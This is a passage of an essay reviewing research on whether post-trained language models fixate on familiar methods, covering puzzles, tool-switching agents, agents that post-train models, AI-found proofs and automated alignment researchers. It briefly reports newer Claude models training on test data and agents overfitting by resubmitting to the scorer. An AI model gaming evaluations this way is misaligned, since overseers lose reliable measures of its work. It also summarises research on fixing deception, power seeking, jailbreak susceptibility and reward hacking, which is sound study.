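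Limiting how long Qwen3-32B could think had opposite effects on the original and altered problems.

| Limit on thinking | Original AIME | Altered AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 30% |
| 10,000 tokens | 57% | 36% |
| 6,000 tokens | 50% | 40% |
| 2,000 tokens | 29% | 51% |

The mathematics results need some caution, however. Two of the six worked examples in the paper have wrong answers. One accepts x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is zero at that point, and another gives 1/36 as the smallest value of an expression that can equal 1/84. A model that thinks longer may be more likely to find the correct answer and be marked wrong for it. The puzzles have simpler answers, but all 80 are variations on ten ideas.

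The pattern isn't general either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on the puzzles in both modes, and o4-mini did somewhat better on the altered mathematics when it reasoned more. QwQ-32B beat an ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on the puzzles, 38% to 30%. Jang and colleagues call the non-thinking models "base" models, but all of them are post-trained, so the comparison covers only one part of post-training, the training for long reasoning.

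Some of the apparent rigidity may come from guessing what the user meant. Models often treated an odd condition as a typo, and a person who saw a famous puzzle with one strange word might do the same. The most effective of three added hints told the model to take the question as written. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, the same as its score without thinking, and didn't lower its score on the original problems. The paper concludes that rigidity persisted despite the hints, but that fits the results for the other two hints better than for this one.

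*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found a related weakness in models fine-tuned on the worked answers of other reasoning models. Whether these models reason directly or backtrack repeatedly depends partly on irrelevant words in the question. Making the answer begin with "Let" or "To" could change the structure, length and accuracy of the rest.

### Tools that stop working

Psychologists also test flexibility by having people sort cards by a rule and then changing the rule without telling them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25.1% after such a change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the test for agents, which are models run inside a program that lets them use tools.

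Each agent handled scheduling requests for 90 turns, with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice, so the agent could learn of a change only from failure messages. The table shows how often each model used the same combination of groups throughout a stretch between changes, and how many tasks it completed in two of the conditions.

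| Model | Never varied its routine | Completed, no change | Completed, after a change to an unused group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 coped best, but partly by calling several groups at once, including ones that had stopped working. This is more like hedging than switching.

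Ye then added a general rule to the prompt, telling the model to reuse the tool that worked last and to change groups after a failure. On a score that rewards calling only the working group, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86. Much of that rise must come from dropping unnecessary calls, since the agent was already completing most tasks. A fairer measure is the share of turns on which a model missed the working group entirely after it changed to an unused one. This share fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek, so the two stronger models could switch groups when told when to do so. For MiMo it rose from 34% to 44%, and for Gemini it fell only from 61% to 52%.

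### Agents that post-train a model

On tasks that last for hours, an agent can also keep adjusting details without changing its overall plan, which is called strategy lock-in. In the largest study of this, *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to post-train a small base model to score well on a given test. Developers hope to hand over this kind of research, including alignment research, to such agents.

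The researchers analysed 1,338 existing runs, covering seven tests, four small base models and three agent programs. Each run had ten hours on one GPU. The agent started training in 900 of the runs, usually several times. The researchers counted a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of stages as a change of strategy, and anything else, such as a new learning rate or a repaired data format, as a detail.

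The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%) from one training run to the next. Their first choices were also predictable. Most runs in Claude Code began with full SFT, which updates all the model's parameters, while most runs in Codex CLI began with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small add-on.

| Agent program | Usual first strategy | Share of identified first choices | Changes of strategy |
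|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full SFT | 72% | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | PEFT | 90% | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | Full SFT | 66% | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

The difference between Claude Code and Codex CLI held for every combination of test and base model. An agent that chose its method to suit each task should have varied that method more.

The 2.1% figure slightly overstates the rigidity. If every agent that trained anything had changed strategy exactly once, the rate would have been at most about 25%. The researchers could also trace the source of the data in only 1,401 of the pairs. The 38 changes of source are 2.7% of those, so the true overall rate is probably higher than 2.1%. But changes of algorithm were easier to detect, and all 35 of them came from only 16 runs.

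### Three attempts to unlock the strategy

Lim and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked experience, lacked reasoning or did not decide to switch. They had Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, HumanEval or AIME 2025. They excluded newer Claude models from the main experiments because those models gave unstable results or trained on test data.

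To give the agent experience, the researchers added a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. On average, the agent then closed 75% of the gap between the base model and its official post-trained version, up from 49%. But in the three runs the researchers examined closely, one per test, the agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy.

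Those 21 refusals represent fewer than 21 separate decisions, because the evaluator kept repeating the same few suggestions. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning 11 times. The agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and carried out 14 rounds of SFT instead. On AIME, the agent was already using reinforcement learning and three times ignored advice to start with some SFT. In both cases it stayed with the method it had started, so a preference for SFT alone doesn't explain its behavior.

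The evidence on reasoning comes from tracking how many tokens the agent used. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem. The agent used the extra tokens to refine its existing plan. But the experiment didn't vary reasoning separately from experience, so this evidence is weaker than a direct test.

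Finally, a person made the decision for the agent. In one version, a reviewer read the plan before an AIME run and told the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent did this competently and dropped a preparatory stage that it found unnecessary. But after reaching its best score early, it kept adjusting settings and repeating attempts that it had recorded as failures in its own journal. The review changed which strategy the agent fixated on but did not prevent the fixation.

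In the other version, the researchers restarted each of three completed runs from a midpoint with an instruction to switch to a named alternative strategy. They also restarted each run with a request to reconsider the strategy, without naming an alternative.

| After the midpoint | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
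| Told to switch to reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Telling the agent to switch away from SFT raised the GSM8K score by 17.44 points. When asked only to reconsider, the agent stuck with SFT every time, although it had the knowledge, time and computing power to carry out the alternative. The Candidate Masters behaved in much the same way when they looked for a shorter checkmate and kept coming back to the familiar one.

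The gain is less impressive when compared with ordinary runs, which averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval with the same journal, library and evaluator. The GSM8K run that gained 17.44 points had been doing unusually badly, and it was still below average after the instruction to switch. On HumanEval, the instruction brought a weak run up to the average. The researchers also chose the midpoints and the alternatives after seeing how the runs ended, which a supervisor in the middle of a run could not do.

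### Other explanations

Some of these habits must come from pretraining. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could recite the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. Riddles and their answers are common on the web, so a base model would probably make the same mistakes.

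One of the few direct comparisons with base models suggests that post-training can even reduce simple biases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, measured how much a model favours the first option in a list, the most recent example or the most common answer. All three biases were smaller after instruction tuning. But these biases concern where or how often an answer appears, so a model could lose them and still rely too heavily on one method of proof.

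Pretraining is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their models were presumably trained on much the same web pages about fine-tuning, yet they began with different methods. The remaining explanations are post-training and the agent program, with its built-in instructions and tools. In a small set of extra runs, GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, used full SFT in all 24 of its successful training runs inside Claude Code. This suggests the program is responsible, but OpenCode runs also usually began with full SFT, so full SFT may just be the common choice. Running the same model in both programs would help separate the effect of the program from that of post-training.

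The program can't be the only cause, because the four models Ye ran in it behaved very differently. But small changes in how it described the tools had large effects. GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud-storage tools on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when they were presented as rival providers. So some of what looks like a fixed habit is a response to how the program describes the options.

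Limited time and computing power also discourage switching. Reinforcement learning is slow, and an agent with one processor and a few hours left may sensibly prefer another round of SFT. When the agent reconsidered its AIME run, it moved to a less compute-intensive form of SFT because an earlier job still occupied the processors. But the guided runs had enough time left to switch. On AIME, the new training took about three and a half of the nearly five hours remaining. Limited resources therefore can't explain why the agent refused to switch in those cases, though they may explain many of the refusals among the 1,338 runs that had fewer resources.

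The remaining possibility is that agents were right not to switch. Changing the algorithm roughly doubled one model's win rate on a writing test, but in another run it lowered an outside measure of quality from 0.539 to 0.478. Claude Code also changed strategy more often on tests where it did badly. It switched in about 11% of transitions on AIME, where it averaged 5%, and never on BFCL, a test of using software functions, where it averaged 86%. This rough pattern is what one would expect from an agent that responds weakly to failure.

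Switching approaches helps only when the new approach is better. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models that had already resisted one wrong suggestion about a medical question. The next suggestion was either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 tended to accept the right answer and resist the wrong one. Most of the other models accepted both at nearly the same rate. An agent like that would change strategies often and gain little from it.

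### The fourth premise

The fourth premise, that a model stays with a familiar approach when a better one is available, is true of some post-trained models on some tasks. Qwen3 solved puzzles in one mode that it failed in another, and Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out a better training strategy but did not choose it unless prompted. Nobody has established that post-training caused this behavior.

If language models fixate as the chess masters did, removing the familiar solution should restore their performance. The altered problems don't test this, because they make the familiar method fail while leaving its cues in place, like Luchins's last jar problem. The agent study comes closest to a test, since SFT was a reasonable method and reinforcement learning a better one. But it lacked a condition in which the run is restarted with further SFT forbidden and no alternative suggested. If the agent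 then chose reinforcement learning and did well, the parallel with the chess masters would be close.

The results partly support the prediction that stronger solvers fixate less. GPT-5.5 was the strongest and least rigid of the four models in the tool experiment. On the mathematics problems where the old method fails, o1-mini kept 83% of its original score, GPT-4o 59% and the small Llama model 27%. The riddle results were mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell least when the trick was removed, but Claude Opus 4.6, also a leading model at the time, was among those whose performance fell most.

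In the Qwen3 results, by contrast, thinking mode is much better at standard problems and worse at altered ones. This looks more like Dane's account of experts who see the same kind of case every day. Training for long reasoning rewards a model thousands of times for treating a question as a difficult competition problem, and almost never for noticing that it is trivial. If that is the cause, mixing altered problems into training should help, but Jang and colleagues didn't test this.

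Changes to deep rules hurt performance more than changes to appearance, as the bridge experiment would suggest. o1-mini's performance did not drop when the numbers changed but the method still worked. As with the bridge players, the size of a drop alone proves little.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) followed Qwen3-14B-Base through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and through reinforcement learning. SFT pushed some skills, such as working through all the cases, below the base model's level, while reinforcement learning kept the skills more even. But the study tested whether a model could use each skill when a problem called for it, so it doesn't show whether the model picks the right skill when a familiar one is also available.

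A base model can't run a ten-hour research project, so the agent study will probably never have a proper baseline. The short tests could have one now, because a base model can answer the altered riddles if the prompt includes a few solved examples in the right format. Researchers could also give the same riddles to the Olmo 3 checkpoints. If fixation rose between those checkpoints while accuracy on ordinary questions held steady, post-training would be the likely cause.

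## Whether post-trained models find new approaches

In the second half of 2026, post-trained models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science. These results don't clearly refute the fifth premise, that post-training leads a model to find fewer new approaches, because a model can reach a new result by an old approach. Outsiders also can't test the base versions of the models that made the largest discoveries.

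### Three kinds of novelty

An answer is new to a model if it differs from what the model usually produces for the same prompt. The subtraction route is new to a model that always lists the primes below 20 and adds them, even though people have long known about it. A result is new to the field if nobody had established it before, and a method is if nobody had approached that kind of problem in the same way, though people can disagree about what counts as the same way.

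A new result can come from an old method. Anyone who multiplies two random 40-digit numbers by the method taught in school will almost certainly get a number nobody has written down before.

A method can also be new to the field but typical of the model. A model might apply a technique it often uses to a problem in nine samples out of ten, even though no specialist had tried that technique on the problem. The diversity studies of Olmo 3 and other open models compared answers with one another, while mathematicians judge novelty against the literature.

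### The elliptic-curve records

An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to construct all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, so mathematicians search for curves of higher rank.

In 2006, Noam Elkies raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from 24 to at least 28 by slicing a K3 surface, a geometric object whose slices include many elliptic curves. The record stood for nearly two decades, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun then returned to the same surface. They searched a family of slices with rank 17 for slices with extra independent points, and found one with 12 more, for a total of 29.

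Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits the next two records to an internal version of Anthropic's Claude, together with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, for a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had reached 32. The AI-assisted searches used the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

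Epoch AI had listed the problem hoping that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea". The curves are new, but the central idea was twenty years old. That isn't evidence of fixation, because nobody has shown that Claude passed over a better method.

It is also unclear how much of the plan came from Claude. Alpöge and Howell both know the field well. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they used "a relatively simple prompt", but such a prompt could still include an expert's choice of surface or search method.

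### Central ideas in the new proofs

The permanent of a matrix is the same sum of products as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants are easy to compute, but the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, from the late 1970s, implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

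The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that his first impression is that both proofs begin with a highly nontrivial "compression" and end with diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list. He calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". The journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge as saying that the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Aaronson and Gur can both be right if the novelty lies in the compression. The proofs also bypass geometric complexity theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack this question, so the models did not simply follow the specialists' plan.

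The two companies' proofs came out about four hours apart and use similar techniques, although Anthropic's gives a stronger bound. The compression may be the natural method for any solver strong enough to carry it out, or the models may share a tendency toward certain methods, just as chat models tend to compare time to a river. Either way, two rival models can both use the same method even when it is new to mathematics.

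The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, implies that a wave can focus very sharply only for a brief time, so at a typical moment it is much less focused than at its sharpest. Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the Lean version followed a day later. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the journalist 杨 (2026) describes the key step as a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation. OpenAI contacted outside experts only after it had the proof, so the idea didn't come from them.

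Mathematicians have long built auxiliary objects for proofs in analysis. The auxiliary equation built for this proof is new, but whether it is a new method depends on how far it departs from earlier constructions and whether it works on other problems. The description of it comes from news coverage of OpenAI's announcement, which is weaker evidence than a specialist's assessment would be.

A specialist, Dana Moshkovitz, did assess the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture, which she had worked for many years to prove, implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In messages that her husband published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Codes in this field are ways of writing information so that a few spot checks expose errors. This one was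 neither of the two constructions she named as familiar. Her impressions came from one evening with a paper she found almost unreadable. But she knew the usual codes, and her assessment is the best evidence among these cases for a method new to the field.

Other results break with what specialists believed or were trying to do. One version of Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that this problem had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula. OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition.

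Quanta Magazine reports another case in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The AI avoided a mistake similar to that of the chess specialists who rejected a winning plan because of a learned exception.

A third example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, but OpenAI's models proved that it is 9/4.

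Some proofs are closer to new combinations of known parts. Leech and colleagues discuss a paper that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the spacing of the primes, in a region where nobody had excluded them before. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve.

*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) describes an AI's new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. The usual fast method splits each number into digits, applies a fast Fourier transform (FFT), multiplies the transformed digits one by one and transforms back. The AI's algorithm keeps this structure, but rearranges the digits into a grid whose side lengths are different prime numbers and uses known FFT methods along each side. The key step is to run those transforms in parallel, so that their elementary steps combine into many copies of a simpler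 operation called a Walsh transform. The algorithm can compute a large batch of these with slightly less work than doing each separately. The saving matters only for impractically large numbers, but it makes the running time grow more slowly than n log n, the rate for the best earlier methods. Whether the algorithm counts as a new approach depends on whether one looks at its parts, which are mostly old mathematics, or at how they are combined, which is new.

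People who judge originality early may also miss new ideas. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found that one AI-written proof explained routine preparations at length, then introduced its key technical idea "without any fuss or fanfare". A reader who expects an author to point out the new idea could easily overlook it.

### Search and human guidance

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the papers fully solve 63% of those problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs rather than single objects found by search.

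The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published progress on roughly 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all the results. If so, people had little chance to supply ideas during the work, although only ten proofs were published with their prompts.

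People did choose the problems, which can matter a great deal. Zvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after an earlier OpenAI release had solved ten open problems, other models proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models were already able to prove it, but nobody had thought to ask them.

Human involvement was also small in two other cases. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model working autonomously disproved a geometric conjecture related to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and that the mathematicians who checked the proof considered it a novel breakthrough. In November, three computer scientists published a linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a whole network with the lowest total weight. They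 used GPT-6.2 Astra, then checked and simplified its work. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention".

New results can be counted exactly in the programming game TIS-100, because players have spent a decade competing to solve its puzzles with fewer steps, processors or instructions. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual but withheld the players' leaderboard. Each model had one scored attempt of 10 to 45 minutes at each of 55 puzzles. Together the models found 133 trade-offs between these three measures that were better than any on record, across 18 puzzles. Players improved on most of the models' programs within days, so the models had found good directions without exhausting them. A record doesn't necessarily mean that a model found a new approach, since a known trick can also produce one.

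All these counts cover only successes. If a model failed 3,000 of the 4,000 problems because it fixated on one approach, OpenAI's list of results would look the same. Entrenchment would show in the failures, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts only for the ten proofs that came with prompts.

### Recombination or selection

One explanation for these discoveries is that models recombine what they have read. In *How AI solved an open math problem*, Hulick quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who says models "are good at combining existing things". Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, thinks AI is most useful for exploring "a thousand dead ends" to find a connection that people had missed. Neither treats this as trivial, but if this explanation is right, the ideas come from the people who wrote the training text.

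*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues against giving those people the credit. It draws on Donald Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention, in which knowledge grows when someone or something produces variants without knowing which will work and keeps those that pass a test. In RLVR, the sampled answers are the variants and the checking program applies the test. The paper concludes that RLVR is a genuine selection process and that the resulting knowledge belongs to the system.

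The argument depends on what "blind" means. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) explains that Campbell chose the word to cover more than random variation. Pretraining makes a model's samples far from random, but they can still be blind if the model can't predict which will succeed. This fits hard problems, where most attempts fail, but not easy ones, where the model can already produce the solution and the checker only confirms it.

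Recombining existing things can produce new ones. Sexual reproduction recombines existing genes, for example, and evolution still produces new organisms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who deserves credit, which is a separate question from how often a model leaves a familiar approach.

The supply of variation matters more for the fifth premise. Selection uses up variation, and in biology mutation replaces it. But ordinary RLVR draws each batch of answers from a model whose range of answers has already been narrowed by training on earlier batches. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that adaptation needs exploration for its own sake as well as progress towards a goal. So Campbell's theory can explain how RLVR produces something new, and also gives a reason to expect the process to stall.

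*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) tested a way to keep a model's solutions varied. The researchers trained a model without an answer key by rewarding answers that agreed with the majority, which made its solutions much less varied. They then added a reward for reasoning that differed from the model's other solutions. A small Qwen3 base model trained on AIME 2024 solved 37.9% of AIME 2025 problems within 16 attempts with the novelty reward and 18.5% without it. Rewarding agreement penalizes unpopular answers even when they are right, so the difference would probably be smaller if answers were rewarded for being correct.

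*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compares a post-trained model with its base model, a comparison that is missing for the mathematical discoveries. The model solved problems in an artificial world by rewriting strings of symbols according to fixed rules. The researchers knew everything it had seen in pretraining, which consisted of chains of simple rewrites. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final answer taught the model to combine these simple steps into strategies. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

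That is recombination, and it also produced strategies the base model hardly ever used. Here, reinforcement learning widened solution coverage, though in a setting much simpler than mathematics.

### Research ideas that repeat

Outside mathematics, ideas take longer to test than to produce, so studies often rely on expert opinion. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 researchers write or review proposals for projects on language models. The reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from a model, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' (5.6 against 4.8 out of 10). But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct, and a reviewer who saw only one idea couldn't notice that repetition.

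Later work suggested that the AI's ideas were weaker than they had first seemed. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out the proposals, and ratings fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it. These studies tested models from 2024, and none included a base model, so they don't show whether post-training caused the repetition.

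In *EvoSci* (2026), several agents generate and judge ideas over many rounds. The first ideas covered topics such as memory and adaptive learning. Many of those branches died out, and later ideas concentrated on the mechanisms of grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. The researchers interpret this as selection that preserves diversity. But they base this on reading the ideas, and a set of ideas that converges on one theme could equally have lost its diversity.

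### Narrow defaults and many discoveries

A model with narrow habits can still make many discoveries. Given 4,000 different problems, it may solve hundreds with the technique it uses most, provided nobody had managed to apply that technique to them before. A system can also run many attempts and discard the failures, or combine several models. A model that reliably completes long arguments also gets more results from each unusual idea it tries.

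The last point can be put in numbers. Suppose only an unusual approach works on some problem. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Tries the approach | Completes it when tried | Solutions per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Post-trained model | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |
| Equally skilled model that kept its variety | 5% | 20% | 100 |

The post-trained model tries the approach a tenth as often as the base model but solves the problem 20 times as often. With 5,000 attempts and a reliable checker, it would have a 99% chance of succeeding. Observers would then see an original discovery, without seeing that a more varied model could have made it with a tenth of the attempts.

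If "fewer" means fewer than the base model finds, the fifth premise is probably false for research mathematics. The proof about the zeta function is 199 pages long, and base models tend to lose track of an argument long before that. This is a judgment about what base models can do, because nobody has published the base versions' attempts at these problems.

The premise remains untested if "fewer" means fewer new approaches than an equally capable model with more variety would find. OpenAI could test it on the roughly 3,800 problems that its model didn't fully solve. It could train a second version with a novelty reward, match the two on ordinary accuracy, give both the same computing budget, and have mathematicians compare the approaches in both failed and successful attempts.

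## Using these models for alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and AI companies have begun to give some of it to post-trained models. In an ordinary research field, an approach that one group overlooks may occur to another group with different training. A thousand copies of one model have the same habits, so they may all overlook the same approach. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 measured how varied such agents' ideas were and whether variety improved their results, and the findings seem to conflict.

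### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) deals with weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In this study, the weak model was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was a base model with 4 billion. The strong model had to learn to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

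The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and could read the others' findings on a shared forum.

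The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test questions. That can't explain most of the gap, because the best method also did well on other kinds of data. It scored 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging programs, which was still double the human result for programs.

### Teams with and without assigned directions

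In the run that reached 0.97, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents got no directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and finished at almost triple the human score, which would be a little under 0.7.

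To track the spread of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort each one into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, distillation, data filtering and changes to the loss function. They then computed the entropy at each moment, with p now the share of agents working in a family and log₂ replacing ln, so the result is in bits. Entropy is 3.2 bits when nine agents work in nine different families and zero when all nine work in the same one. With six on self-training, two on distillation and one on data filtering, it is 1.2 bits, equivalent to 2.3 equally popular families. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as the agents gathered around a few families, including self-training. The directed team stayed spread out.

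Families are a coarse measure, since two ideas in the same family can differ a lot. And with only one team of each kind, we can't tell whether the directions helped by getting the agents to try different ideas or whether one of them happened to point to a good method.

Trials during development suggest that Claude is poor at generating varied ideas by itself. When it wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily towards directions such as self-training, and agents that worked from it made much less progress. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. A fixed workflow also hurt progress, because it stopped agents from running a quick check before committing to an idea.

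### Alien ideas and the production trial

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call most of the ideas simple and intuitive but describe a few as "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It uses the strong model's embedding of each training example, and gives the example a higher score if:

- a simple classifier can predict the weak teacher's label from the embedding;
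- examples with similar embeddings have the same label;
- there are many such similar examples;
- the teacher was moderately unsure of the label.

The strong model then trains on the top-scoring half.

All four checks use standard statistics, so the idea is a new combination of known parts, like several of the AI-written proofs. The researchers could understand the agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to think of them. "Alien" here means that these researchers would not have proposed the idea. They expect that if developers optimise only for scores, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

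Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but in the technical account it is EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. EM Posterior estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from how strongly the untrained strong model prefers one answer to the other. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

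One failed trial of a second-tier method is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. But the second of two methods failed similarly on the other data, scoring 0.75 on mathematics and making the results on programs worse. Agents tend to find methods that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and spreading a team across method families doesn't prevent that.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

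In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum, a leaderboard and other agents' survey of published methods. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not copy from a stronger model.

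Each method was scored on the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, combined over three to five tests. If any test showed no improvement, the score was zero. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). They also improved results on tests that the agents never saw.

Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

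The agents produced 1,601 methods, and methods for the same fault were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variant of a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. But on two of the faults, the agents switched from SFT to preference training about halfway through, once it scored better, so they showed less strategy lock-in than the agents that post-trained small models in Lim and colleagues' study. A leaderboard that shows other agents' results may make switching easier.

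The 98% figure also doesn't show how much results differed between methods that a count of techniques would mostly group together. In a separate run, agents limited to plain SFT, but still allowed to train the model on its own answers, closed only 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. Adding a KL term towards a frozen copy of the model raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%, and most of their methods also used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state as it writes, to generate less sycophantic answers for training. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

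### Breadth, human ideas and a novelty filter

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. They sorted the methods for each fault into families and computed the entropy of the families over a moving window of 41 methods. Averaged over the ten faults, the entropy stayed near half of its maximum and drifted down slightly, while the best score so far kept rising. This is a weak test, because a best-so-far score can never fall, whatever happens to diversity. Testing whether breadth helps requires comparing broad and narrow teams on the same fault.

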